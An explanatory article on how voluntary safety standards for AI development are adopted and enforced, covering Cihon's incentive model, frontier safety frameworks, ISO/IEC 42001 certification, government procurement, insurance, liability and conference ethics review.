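# How Voluntary Safety Standards for AI Development Are Adopted and Enforced

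## What is a process standard for AI development, and why is it hard to spread?

A standard is a written rule that many organisations use for making something or doing a piece of work. Voluntary safety standards for AI development are rules for the companies and laboratories that train AI models. They cover, for example, which dangerous abilities to test a model for, when to run the tests, who inside the company must approve the next step, and how to keep thieves from copying the finished model. No law compels a company to accept a voluntary standard, though governments sometimes write one into law later.

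The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), the best-known international standards bodies, define a standard as a consensus document, approved by a recognised body, with rules or guidelines "for activities or their results". Roberts and Ziosi, in *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, use this formal definition rather than a looser one that includes rules from business consortia and open-source communities. The looser definition is hard to avoid in AI safety, because most of the rules that leading developers work under come from the developers themselves.

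### Products and processes, networks and enforcement

The ISO/IEC phrase "activities or their results" covers both process and product standards. A product standard concerns the thing sold, such as its dimensions or test performance, while a process standard concerns how an organisation works, including the tests it runs, the reviews it holds and the records it keeps. *Standards for AI Governance* (Cihon, 2019), a report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, also divides standards by incentives. Each party to a network standard gains by doing what the others do. An enforced standard needs checks and penalties because the follower bears a burden while other people get much of the benefit.

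| | Product standard | Process standard |
|---|---|---|
| **Network standard** | Wi-Fi connection protocols (IEEE 802.11) | Quality management (ISO 9001) |
| **Enforced standard** | Paper with Forest Stewardship Council certification | Environmental management (ISO 14001) |

A laptop maker that departs from the Wi-Fi protocol harms mainly itself, so no inspector is needed. ISO 9001, which covers methods of work, similarly rewards compliance because a parts supplier that follows it becomes predictable to foreign buyers and wins contracts more easily. Forest certification is different, since careful forestry costs money and the paper looks the same either way. It also fits the product column slightly awkwardly because it concerns how people managed the forest, but the paper carries a label that buyers can see in the shop. ISO 14001 covers how an organisation manages the environmental effects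 of its operations, and its products need not carry a label that tells shoppers this.

Cihon models enforced standards as a Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose each of two firms can take a precaution that costs it 3 units and spares both firms 2 units of harm each. If both take it, each gains 2 + 2 − 3 = 1. If only one does, that firm ends at 2 − 3 = −1 and the other gains 2. Whatever its rival does, a firm is 1 unit better off skipping the precaution. So both skip it and end at 0, although both would have preferred 1.

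Cihon's solution is an institution that has some means of enforcement and offers a benefit only to those who follow the standard. In the example, a certificate worth 2 units to its holder makes taking the precaution the better choice whatever the rival does. If the rival also takes it, taking the precaution yields 3 units and skipping it yields 2. If the rival does not, taking it yields 1 and skipping it yields 0.

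Certification in this sense is a statement by an outside body, public or private, that an organisation meets a standard. Under self-certification, the company makes the claim itself, and a regulator may punish it if the claim is false. Checks can continue afterwards through periodic audits, applications to renew the certificate, or investigations after a whistleblower's report or a visible failure.

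### Distance from the sale

Safety rules for AI research belong in the bottom right cell of the table, among the practices Cihon calls "transaction-distant". Cihon's central claim is that the further a practice lies from ordinary market transactions, the harder it is to create incentives for a standard without outside intervention. Cihon therefore argues that an enforced process standard to make basic AI research safer will probably not arise unless the AI community makes a "concerted effort" to bring it about. Elsewhere the report says that "external stakeholders" would also have to take part.

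Companies normally adopt costly standards because of outside requirements or incentives. A large company can write a standard into its contracts with component suppliers. Governments can do the same when they buy, as the US Department of Defense does for software. Customers may prefer a certified supplier, and a certified firm may pay lower insurance premiums or have a better defence in a lawsuit. A World Trade Organization agreement also requires member states to use suitable international standards where these exist, but it covers only products and their related processes, which on Cihon's reading leaves out fundamental AI research.

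Nearly all of these channels depend on a purchase, so they have little effect on an experiment inside a laboratory, long before any product exists. There is no purchase contract to include the rule in, and no customer who could tell whether the researchers had run the check. The precaution immediately delays the laboratory's work and takes up staff time, while the benefit (a lower chance of some accident) goes largely to strangers. The remaining options are direct regulation and pressure from people who care about safety for reasons unrelated to a purchase.

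Cihon reasons from incentives and precedent here and offers no measurements. The precedents support the argument. Cihon found many standards for product specifications and development processes, and some for safety in biological laboratories, but none that governed fundamental research approaches. Costly process standards can spread, as ISO 14001 has, but the firms that adopted it had regulators and customers who could take notice of the certificate.

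Later evidence suggests that market pressure does little to spread standards, even for AI models that are on sale. Roberts and Ziosi interviewed 50 experts on AI standards, who said that adoption of international standards was low. In some industries, a few dominant buyers can force all their suppliers to get certified. General-purpose AI models sell into every sector, so buying power is more dispersed. Interviewees also said that OpenAI and several other advanced AI companies were largely absent from the formal standards bodies. Their explanation was similar to Cihon's: an AI model works well without a shared safety standard, whereas the internet could not function without shared protocols. The interviews focused on fairness in language models, so they are only indirect evidence about research safety.

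### What such a standard could look like

Cihon's sketch begins with a simple checklist that researchers would fill in before starting a project. It would record a precise specification of the system, the measures taken to make it robust, and the methods of assurance, meaning how people will monitor and control it. Developers could build the checklist into a software package, so that a researcher would have to answer questions about risks and mitigations before training a model.

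In a more developed version, laboratories would certify that they follow a set of best practices, and certification could later be connected to monitoring of high-risk projects. That would take separate documents to define the categories of risk, set the practices for each category, and govern certification and monitoring. Cihon gives the example of monitoring researchers' use of large amounts of computing hardware in real time, and acknowledges that such a regime may be new. The sequence matters because a checklist that nobody collects is easy to fill in badly, while real-time monitoring is much harder to fake but also much harder to get a laboratory to accept.

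### The frontier safety framework

The closest thing to a process standard in use today is the frontier safety framework, a policy in which a developer of the most capable general AI models states which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic and OpenAI published the first examples late that year. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve companies with such a policy by December 2025, including Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI.

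The documents differ a good deal, but most are built from the same parts:

- **Capability thresholds.** These are levels of ability at which a model would pose a severe risk. One of Anthropic's in the 2025 comparison was the ability to give significant help to people with basic technical training in making and using chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.
- **Tests.** The developer tries to draw out the model's full ability, at stated times before, during or after release.
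- **Safeguards.** Some protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. Others restrict what users can get a released model to do.
- **Governance.** A named officer or committee decides, a board or outside experts may review the decision, and the company has a procedure for revising the policy.

An if-then commitment ties these parts together by requiring that if a model can do X, safeguard Y must be in place. *Implementing Frontier AI Frameworks*, a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, divides the commitment into two thresholds that apply in sequence. A model that crosses the first, the "enabling capability" threshold, could contribute to extreme harm if released without further protection. For the second, the developer asks whether the risk that remains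 after adding safeguards is acceptable for release or more training. If-then commitments are attractive because a company need not pay for safeguards against an ability no model yet has, but has already said what it will do when such a model appears.

Parts of these frameworks apply well before a model is sold. Under the OpenAI policy that METR quotes, a model at the "High" threshold needs safeguards before deployment, while one at the "Critical" threshold needs them during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. By METR's count, all twelve policies contain deployment safeguards, and eleven cover the security of model weights, which companies have commercial reasons to protect anyway. Only eight set conditions for halting development. This pattern fits Cihon's argument, but twelve documents are a small sample, and only nine include a commitment to halt deployment, one more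 than for development.

The frameworks also have gaps that an older kind of standard would fill. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) compared five of them with the ISO family of risk management standards. The paper found that the company documents were concrete about frontier dangers but often didn't explain why a threshold was set where it was, or how a test result translates into the likelihood and severity of harm. Most were also vague about the staff and money behind the plan. The ISO standards have a careful structure, refined over decades of use, but are too abstract to give a frontier developer much specific help.

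### Who writes the standards

Besides the companies and their Forum, the industry consortium MLCommons writes safety benchmarks, which are standard sets of tests. Among the formal bodies, the IEEE, the engineers' association behind the Wi-Fi standard, has a series of standards on the ethics of autonomous systems. SC 42, a joint ISO and IEC committee, runs the largest programme. Its April 2026 meeting in Singapore drew more than 35 national bodies and over 250 experts, according to IDM's *Singapore pushes global GenAI testing benchmark* (2026), and considered a Singaporean proposal for testing generative AI.

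By mid-2026 the ISO catalogue listed dozens of published standards and drafts from SC 42, none of which mentioned frontier AI in its title. The published process standards include one for AI management systems (ISO/IEC 42001), one that sets requirements for the bodies that audit and certify those management systems, and one for assessing the impact of an AI system. Guidance on human oversight was close to publication. Work on red teaming (attacking a system to find its faults) and on the data an incident report should contain was at an early stage.

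Process standards are hard to spread partly because they are slow to write. Roberts and Ziosi report that an ISO standard takes between 18 and 36 months, and they conclude that such bodies should standardise settled, higher-level practice and leave the newest technical questions to quicker institutions. The interviewees described ISO/IEC 42001, which covers settled practice of this kind, as the exception to low adoption. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) points out that most ISO and IEC standards are also behind a paywall, which makes it harder for outsiders to hold a company to one.

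Governments can change the incentives by giving a standard legal weight. In July 2026 the European bodies CEN and CENELEC published EN 18286, a quality management standard for organisations that provide AI systems. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as the first standard in support of the EU's AI Act. Digital Policy Alert records that it became applicable as a harmonised standard on 14 October, which means that companies that follow it can presume they meet the matching legal requirements. EN 18286 supports Cihon's point by providing the opposite case, a process standard that companies have a strong reason to follow because they want access to the European market. It has little effect on research that never leads to a sale.

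Work aimed at frontier developers is newer. In June, ANSI's *Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) announced a formal US project to write a framework covering the whole cycle of managing frontier risks. The Frontier Model Forum's director publicly supported the project. In September, CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reported that the three companies were considering a self-regulatory organisation. Stan (2026) reported in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that its model was FINRA, through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves under government supervision.

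In October, the British government's AI Security Institute set out *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), which proposes working with developers on best practice that "could later inform formal technical standards". The institute says it does not want to impose requirements, and that it is acting because risks now emerge earlier, "during AI development itself". Cihon expected standards to need the most help at this stage, which is far from any market transaction.

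### From signing to being checked

A company can go through four stages with any of these documents. It signs when it publicly accepts a pledge or standard, often one that others wrote. It publishes a policy when it states in its own words what it will do, with thresholds and responsible officers. It carries out the policy when its staff run the promised tests and put the safeguards in place for a particular model by a particular date. It is checked when someone outside its control examines the evidence. Signing and publishing are forms of adoption, and carrying out the policy is compliance.

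Some companies commit to a standard but don't carry it out. By METR's figures, twenty companies had signed the 2024 Seoul commitments to publish a safety framework, and twelve had published one by December 2025. California's Senate Bill 53 makes part of this voluntary practice mandatory for large frontier developers and lists the steps separately, requiring a developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" its framework. A company could publish an excellent policy and then skip a test, or run every test and publish nothing. An auditor who certifies a company under ISO/IEC 42001 has examined its management system, not whether the safeguards on its newest model work.

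## Why would a company adopt a safety rule that no customer pays for?

Cihon's certificate changes a firm's choice only if somebody outside the firm values it and firms that skip the precaution can't get it. Political scientists have studied both conditions in environmental programmes, where hundreds of thousands of facilities have accepted rules that go beyond the law.

### Safety rules as clubs

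*Green Clubs* (Potoski and Prakash, 2013) treats these programmes as voluntary clubs, groups of firms that accept a costly rule in return for benefits that only members get. The idea comes from the economics of things like toll bridges, which many people can use at once but whose owners can turn away anyone who hasn't paid. In an environmental club, the shared good is the reputation that comes with the certificate. Each member can use it without taking anything from the others, and firms outside the club can't use it. Members pay for it mainly through the cost of following the rules, while everyone gets the cleaner air.

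The reputation helps a firm because some consumers, lenders, regulators and campaigners would favour a careful firm but can't see inside the plant to identify one. A firm that announces its own good conduct isn't very believable, since a careless firm can announce the same thing and either can drop the promise later. A club's rules are harder to drop. ISO, for example, changes a standard only when two-thirds of the members that took part in drafting it and three-quarters of all voting members agree. A frontier safety framework lacks this protection because the developer writes it and can revise it alone.

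A club also needs ways to catch members who enjoy the reputation but ignore the rules. Potoski and Prakash name three such "swords": outside audits, public disclosure and sanctions. Swords cost money, and strict rules drive some firms away. Lax rules attract more firms but change their behavior less, and membership no longer distinguishes a firm once every firm has joined. *Government Clubs*, by Coglianese and Nash, describes the same tension in the clubs that the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) runs.

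ISO 14001 is the most widely adopted of these clubs and one of the most studied. Setting up a management system and having it audited initially cost from $25,000 to more than $100,000 per facility, according to *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, a 2005 study by Potoski and Prakash of about 3,700 American facilities regulated under the Clean Air Act. They estimate that certified plants spent less time in breach of the law than they would have without joining. The estimate accounts for each plant's past record and for the possibility that better-run plants were more likely to join, but without an experiment, some unmeasured differences between the plants may remain. Other clubs, including the chemical industry's, had no discernible effect on their members' environmental performance.

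The interviews in the 2005 study are relevant to AI too. Only one of the three plant managers described the certificate as a signal to consumers, but all nine environmental regulators recognised it as a sign of some commitment. Twelve interviews are not many, but they suggest that a club can work without consumers' attention if some other audience notices it.

### When cheating pays

A small calculation with invented numbers shows what such a club needs to keep its members honest. Let c be the cost of complying, b the benefit of membership, p the probability that someone detects a cheat, and L what the cheat then loses. A member that complies gets b − c, a member that cheats gets b − pL on average, and a firm that stays out gets 0. The table sets c at 10 and L at 40.

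| | b = 12, p = 0.3 | b = 12, p = 0.1 | b = 6, p = 0.1 | b = 6, p = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Join and comply** | 2 | 2 | −4 | −4 |
| **Join and cheat** | 0 | 8 | 2 | −6 |
| **Stay out** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Best choice** | Comply | Cheat | Cheat | Stay out |

When b is 12, a firm gains more by cheating than by complying if p is below 0.25, because 12 − 40p is then more than 2. At p = 0.1, an honest member still gains 2, so a scrupulous firm might stay, even though it would gain 8 by cheating. If b falls to 6 and p stays at 0.1, honest members lose 4 and cheats gain 2, so only cheats join.

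The benefit b does not affect the choice between complying and cheating, which depends only on whether pL exceeds c. A more prestigious certificate therefore attracts more cheats and does not by itself make members honest. Better audits alone are not enough either. In the last column, auditors catch cheats often enough to deter them, but c still exceeds b, so members leave. An honest club needs both b and pL to exceed c. Over time, the two conditions also affect each other, because outsiders who learn that members cheat will stop valuing the certificate.

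Both b and p fall as a model gets further from the market. Cihon's point about missing buyers explains why b falls. The probability p falls because users may find a fault in a product, but not in a model that the laboratory keeps to itself. Together, these changes move the laboratory from the first column of the table to the third.

This calculation leaves out companies whose managers believe in the rule or whose staff insist on it. At other companies, someone outside has to increase the benefit of following the rule or the risk of being caught breaking it. Outside parties differ considerably in how much access they can get inside a laboratory.

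### Business customers and ISO/IEC 42001

Large buyers did much to spread ISO 14001. The American car industry requires its direct suppliers, and their suppliers, to adopt it. Potoski and Prakash found that firms in exporting countries adopt the standard more readily when it is common in the countries they sell to.

The nearest equivalent in AI is ISO/IEC 42001, a management standard published in December 2023. A company that follows it has to assign responsibility for AI risks, assess them, document its decisions, monitor performance and respond to problems. Private certification bodies audit the companies. In summer 2026 the Center for European Policy Analysis described the certificate as "AI's first global trust mark" and listed Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and IBM as holders. It said nervous corporate customers value the certificate as evidence of an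 outside audit.

The certificates mostly cover what the companies sell. AWS's certificate, announced in November 2024, covered four named products, and a follow-up audit a year later produced no findings. *Microsoft 365 Copilot Achieves ISO/IEC 42001:2023 Certification* (Bell, 2025) announced one for Microsoft's office assistant. IBM's certificate applies to the management system for its Granite language models. Anthropic (2025) described its own more broadly, as covering policies for designing, developing and deploying AI systems, and named Schellman as the auditor. The Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025) also records the certificate.

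OpenAI's place on the list is doubtful. OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026), updated in late July, shows which audits cover its eight business products. These are security and privacy audits, under a scheme called SOC 2 and the standards ISO/IEC 27001 and 27701. Neither that page nor OpenAI's *Trust Portal* lists an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. The confusion may come from Microsoft's certificate. According to Enterprise AI World's *Microsoft’s Azure AI Foundry Models and Security Copilot Achieve ISO/IEC 42001 Certification*, it covers a catalogue that includes OpenAI models sold through Microsoft's Azure cloud. The certificates OpenAI does hold fit the theory rather well, because information security protects the customer's own data, and a business will pay for that sooner than for the safety of strangers.

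Worldwide numbers for ISO/IEC 42001 certification are small and rough. NovelVista, a training company, cites an estimate of about 350 certified organisations by mid-2026 and notes that ISO keeps no official consolidated count. GlobalSTD's *ISO Survey 2024* (2025) gives 676,232 certificates for ISO 14001 and doesn't list ISO/IEC 42001. ISO 14001 is much older, so it is fairer to compare the two at the same age. ISO 14001 started in 1996 and had over 36,000 registered facilities by 2001, growing at about 50% a year. That implies more than 10,000 when it was two and a half years old, as ISO/IEC 42001 was in mid-2026. This early ISO 14001 count is of facilities rather than organisations, but that can't account for a gap of this size.

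Some of the experts Roberts and Ziosi interviewed gave reasons for the slow start. Language models change so often that a certificate for one model may lose its value soon after the auditor issues it, which favours certifying the organisation instead. Companies also face many overlapping documents from standards bodies, industry groups and government institutes, and interviewees described a general sense of being overwhelmed by the choice.

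Customer demand affects development to some extent, because an auditor of a management system looks at how a company built the product it sells. That demand doesn't extend to systems the company doesn't sell.

### Government buyers

Cihon explains that when the US Department of Defense buys software, a project manager decides whether to use a standard and, if so, cites it in the request for proposals, puts it in the contract and later judges the supplier against it. European Union rules go further, requiring member states to draw on European or international standards in procurement where these exist. A buyer as large as the department could in principle require a supplier to apply a safety rule to all its research, but the department tells its managers to tailor a standard to the project and remove whatever falls outside it, so its requirements again cover little beyond what it is buying.

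In 2026 the same department pressed Anthropic, an AI developer that had signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, to loosen its rules. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, while the department wanted access for all lawful purposes. The talks failed, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) explains that the designation restricts both the military's use of Claude and its contractors' use of it in Pentagon work.

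Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two separate legal designations. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one of them as "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). According to *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), the judge distinguished between a customer rejecting a supplier's terms and buying elsewhere, which is allowed, and the government going on to order other agencies to cut ties or bar contractors from unrelated business with the company, which is not. On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority found "ample support" for it, according to *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026). Anthropic said it disagreed and was considering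 a further appeal.

The case shows that b can be negative, because a developer that keeps a restriction may lose the contract and then part of its business with the buyer's other suppliers. Even under Judge Lin's more favourable ruling, the Pentagon can still buy from a company that sets fewer conditions. However, the dispute was over what a customer may do with a finished model, not over a laboratory's internal tests.

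### Trade rules

International trade law is one reason standards for goods spread between countries. If a country ignores a suitable international standard and requires its own specification for an imported device, its trading partners can object under the World Trade Organization's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade and eventually bring a dispute.

The agreement covers only products and their related processes. It applies to a rule on how a factory sterilises syringes, for example, because sterilisation affects the syringes that cross the border. A rule on when a laboratory must stop an experiment falls outside it, because the experiment produces no traded good that an importing country could refuse, and so no exporter faces a barrier to complain about.

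The agreement may not help even with AI products. Cihon notes that scholars disagree about whether it covers digital goods with no physical form, since trade law may treat them as services. It also affects only the content of the rules a country chooses to have, and doesn't oblige the country to regulate anything. Governments can depart from international standards to deal with urgent problems of safety or national security. Few disputes have been resolved successfully.

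### Insurers and courts

An insurer can reward precautions for purely financial reasons. Suppose a precaution cuts the yearly chance of a $100 million claim from 2% to 1%. The insurer's expected cost falls by $1 million a year, and it can pass part of the saving on as a lower premium. To do so, it must know which clients took the precaution, so it has a reason to want audits and certificates. Nuclear insurers use plants' safety ratings in this way. AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents, is a similar attempt to make certification against a set of safeguards a route to insurance cover.

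Cihon's claim that standards can lower premiums rests on research into cybersecurity certification, which may not apply to frontier AI. Insurers set prices from past claims, and there is no long record of claims for severe AI accidents. An insurer that can't price the risk may exclude AI-related losses from its policy, which leaves the developer with no premium to reduce. The developer still has a reason to take care, because it bears the losses itself, but only up to the amount that would bankrupt it. The accidents that most worry people in AI safety would cost more than that. A risky experiment that harms nobody also produces no claim, so the insurer won't learn of it unless the policy requires laboratory inspections.

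Negligence law gives companies one reason to adopt a safety standard. It makes a company liable for harm that it caused by failing to take reasonable care. Judges can look to an accepted industry standard to decide what was reasonable, so following one helps a defendant, though it doesn't guarantee a win. In *The T.J. Hooper*, an American case from 1932, a court held tugboat owners liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs carried no working radios to receive the weather forecast, even though most tug owners hadn't installed radios. Legislators could strengthen the protection that standards offer. Cihon cites a proposal by the legal scholar Matthew Scherer to encourage AI certification by reducing the liability of those who obtain it.

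Liability can also discourage companies from adopting safety rules. A developer that publishes a detailed rule and then breaks it gives anyone who sues it a ready argument. Potoski and Prakash found a similar worry in their 2005 study of ISO 14001. Outside audits could uncover legal violations, and firms feared that regulators would punish them for the violations they disclosed. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise a company to adopt vague standards, or none.

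Liability reaches further than customer pressure in one respect, because a stranger who has no contract with the company can sue. A company whose unreleased model escaped or was stolen could face such a claim. But the claimant has to show who caused the harm and how, and most of the evidence about an accident inside a laboratory is kept there, so p in the table is low again.

### Investors

Investors buy a share of the whole company, so theirs is the one ordinary transaction that covers its experiments as well as its products. They also lose money if an accident or scandal damages the firm. Potoski and Prakash suggest in the 2013 review that investors in the chemical industry may give a firm no credit for joining a safety club but still penalise it for staying out, especially once its competitors have joined.

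If investors in AI companies think like this, it would help explain why so many developers have published a frontier safety framework without a law requiring it. Developers would have much less reason to make the framework strict or carry it out than to publish it, because the penalty falls on companies that have none. This reasoning extrapolates from the chemical industry and isn't based on any measurement of AI investors. Investors in a fast-moving field also have an obvious reason to resist safety rules, since they share fully in the profits of reaching the market first and bear only a small part of any harm to the public. Within a company, managers can find it hard to justify the expense when the only return is that nothing bad happens.

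### Forestalling regulation, or shaping it

Regulators can regulate research directly, because a law can apply even when nothing is sold. The prospect of such a law gives companies two motives for adopting a standard early. They may hope to show that the industry can regulate itself and needs no new law, or they may expect a law anyway and want it to resemble what they already do.

Environmental programmes provide some evidence that members get gentler treatment from regulators. The head of the EPA invited firms to join its 33/50 programme and promised participants no special favours. According to research that Potoski and Prakash review, inspection rates then fell by 6.6% for participants and rose by 8% for firms that stayed out. Relief from government rules was an important reason for joining the European Union's environmental management scheme. Many American agencies, including the EPA,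 may not legally offer such relief.

Campaigners tend to distrust clubs of this kind, suspecting that they exist to make concerned people think somebody is dealing with the problem. Potoski and Prakash accept that some voluntary programmes impose no real obligations. But they argue that founders' motives matter less than whether members behave differently, and that a programme founded to avoid government intervention can become a serious one.

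A company has less reason to adopt a safety rule to forestall legislation if it expects none for years. According to CEPA, the EU had postponed some of the most demanding duties in its AI Act until 2027 and 2028, Britain had chosen oversight by existing regulators over a general AI law, and the United States was relying on existing laws, state rules and voluntary guidance. Where lawmakers have acted, as California's did with Senate Bill 53, developers with an existing safety framework had already paid part of the cost of complying.

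Forestalling a law is a flawed reason to join a club, because if the industry's good behaviour persuades a legislature to hold off, the companies that did nothing escape the law too. Each company would therefore rather leave the effort to others. Potoski and Prakash observe that industry clubs often get started anyway because a few large firms have so much to lose from a shared bad reputation that they pay for the effort themselves. The same could plausibly happen in frontier AI, which has only a handful of large developers.

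Once a law binds some of those firms, they can come to favor wider regulation. Cihon gives the example of DuPont, which faced American environmental regulation and then lobbied for a global ban on ozone-depleting chemicals so that its foreign competitors would have to meet the same rules. An AI developer that has already paid for a safety process under one state's law has a similar reason to want the law extended to all other developers.

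## What can researchers, employees and the public achieve by pressure alone?

Customers, insurers and trade rules have little influence over an experiment that never leads to a sale. Other researchers, the laboratory's own staff and the public may still care how the laboratory runs it, and they can influence a developer through community pressure, which requires no legal power.

Researchers who run a conference can refuse a paper if its authors skipped a precaution. Skilled researchers are scarce, so a developer that wants to hire and keep them has a reason to work in ways they approve of. Outside groups can publish ratings that embarrass poor performers, and campaigners can take a broken promise to journalists and lawmakers. Employees can object inside the company or tell outsiders what happened. In the earlier calculation of when a club's members cheat, a good name among researchers adds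 to b, the benefit of membership. Employees can raise p, the chance that someone detects a cheat, because few other people see an unreleased model.

Cihon expects formal standards to strengthen this pressure, and describes four ways a standard can change a research culture. The standard's criteria establish what an organisation expects of its researchers. By adopting the standard, the organisation acknowledges that outsiders have a stake in its internal procedures. Researchers repeat the required steps until they become routine. When developers build the steps into software, as with Cihon's checklist, the steps reach even people who have never read the standard. Cihon adds that campaigners could reward responsible laboratories with better public opinion and access to talented researchers. These mechanisms are plausible, but Cihon doesn't measure any of them. A year later, a leading AI conference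 ran something close to a test of them.

### The NeurIPS impact statements

The Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS) is one of the main places where AI researchers publish. For its 2020 meeting, it required every submission to include a statement of the work's broader impact, covering ethical aspects and good and bad consequences for society. The statement didn't count towards the page limit, and researchers with very theoretical work could write that the requirement did not apply to them.

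The organisers were unclear about the penalty. *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos, 2021) points out that the call for papers allowed rejection on ethical grounds, while the conference's FAQ ruled out rejecting a paper solely for its statement. A separate ethics review had more force. Reviewers could flag a paper, and flagged papers with strong technical reviews went to a group of ethics advisers. According to *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021), 13 papers reached the advisers. The conference rejected four of them and accepted seven on condition that the authors revised the statement or removed problematic data. The advisers saw about one in 700 of the more than 9,000 submissions.

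*AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2021) analysed the statements in all 1,898 accepted papers. The statements averaged 169 words, and about 10% of papers effectively opted out. Engagement depended heavily on the paper's subject.

| Subject area | Opted out | Average length (words) |
|---|---|---|
| Theory | 25% | 117 |
| Optimization | 24% | 118 |
| Applications | 2% | 203 |
| Social aspects of machine learning | 1% | 211 |
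| **All papers** | **10%** | **169** |

The requirement drew the least response from the research furthest from practical use, which is where Cihon expected standards to work less well. Theorists may have had less to say, and the conference had told them they could opt out. Even so, three-quarters of theory papers included some attempt at a statement.

Authors also tended to dwell on the benefits. Ashurst and colleagues counted 4.6 words meaning "positive" in the average statement and 3.6 meaning "negative", which they call a crude measure. Nanayakkara and colleagues read 300 statements and found that some left out negative consequences entirely. In *Like a Researcher Stating Broader Impact For the Very First Time* (2020), a survey of 50 researchers, most respondents had spent less than two hours on their statements, although 16% had asked for outside help. The longest statement, at 4,337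 words, was in OpenAI's GPT-3 paper. It covered misuse, fairness and energy use in detail, and some of the paper's authors had worked mainly on those questions.

Ashurst and colleagues conclude that the process rewarded minimal effort, because authors had to include a statement but it didn't have to be good. They also warn against judging the idea on a single year with little guidance. After that one year, in 2021, the conference replaced the separate section with a checklist. One question was whether authors had discussed potential negative impacts. Any such discussion now counted towards the page limit, though authors got an extra page for this and other new requirements. The 2024 version, reproduced in *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers* (2024), let authors answer "No" or "NA" if they explained why.

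NeurIPS still requires the checklist. Its current handbook (2026) tells authors to consider negative impacts but lets them discuss these anywhere in the paper. It tells reviewers that a "no" on the checklist is usually not a reason to reject. Ethics reviewers can comment on a flagged paper but can't reject it, though the programme chairs can in extreme cases. A much firmer rule bars research whose main goal is to make weapons more lethal.

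### Do reviewers' objections change the research?

Authors can write a thoughtful statement without changing their research. Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues (2026), in *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review*, looked for changes in the research itself. They studied another major conference, the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), because it makes all its submissions and reviews public. From 2022 to 2026, ICLR reviewers flagged 2,498 submissions for ethics review, of which 1,857 were rejected or withdrawn. The team matched 446 of these to a later public version and compared the two versions on the issue the reviewer had raised.

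In 217 cases the authors had changed nothing relevant, and in another 153 they had mainly changed how they described the work. In the remaining 76 cases (17%), they had changed their methods or procedures, for example by removing personal identifiers, obtaining consent or adding safety evaluations.

The true effect of a flag could be larger or smaller than 17%. The sample leaves out authors who abandoned a project because of a flag. It also leaves out flagged papers that ICLR accepted, whose authors had the most reason to satisfy their reviewers. But some of the 76 may have changed their methods for unrelated reasons, and there is no comparison group of unflagged papers. A reviewer can also be wrong, in which case authors are right to leave the method alone.

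The team read the full review history in 25 cases. Authors often made concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, then left those concessions out of the next version. Usually only one of three to five reviewers had raised a given concern, so new reviewers might well miss it. Only three authors agreed to an interview, and one called peer review "really about an editorial process".

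Nishi and colleagues want authors to disclose earlier flags confidentially when they resubmit. Current practice makes it hard for a new panel to learn about them. In its call for ethics reviewers, NeurIPS (2026) promises not to label flagged submissions publicly, and in its handbook it tells reviewers not to look for a paper's previous reviews. Nishi and colleagues also propose an ethics review before the full submission, since by then authors have usually collected their data and run most of their experiments. Medical journals also applied pressure early when they required trials to be registered at the start as a condition of publication.

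Conditions for publication have a documented effect on what researchers publish and probably a smaller one on how they work. Most of the evidence concerns issues such as privacy, consent and fairness. It is unclear whether a conference could get authors to take an expensive precaution against a dangerous capability.

### When developers publish less

Conferences can influence only people who want to publish, and in 2020 the companies wanted to. Ashurst and colleagues found that 39% of accepted NeurIPS papers had at least one author from industry, and OpenAI submitted its GPT-3 paper to the same review as everyone else.

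Leading developers have since become more secretive. *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025), which summarizes Financial Times reporting, describes a six-month embargo on some papers and a rule that researchers get several approvals before publishing. Stanford HAI (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the training code, dataset sizes or training time of several of their largest systems. NeurIPS expects authors to provide enough information for others to reproduce their results, so a company that wants to keep such details secret will often prefer not to submit. Conference rules therefore affect academics, whose careers depend on publishing, much more than the companies training the most capable models.

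Secrecy can also be a precaution. Cihon notes that openly publishing an advanced system could be dangerous, and suggests that a closed laboratory could give outsiders partial information about itself by publicly committing to specific standards. That information is of little use unless outsiders can tell whether the laboratory keeps its commitments.

### Ratings and campaigns

Several outside groups try to monitor AI developers. Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index scores them on what they disclose, the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index grades their safety practices, and the Midas Project tracks whether they keep their promises. A company with a low score could lose staff, customers or political goodwill, and a company willing to improve can use the published criteria to see what to change.

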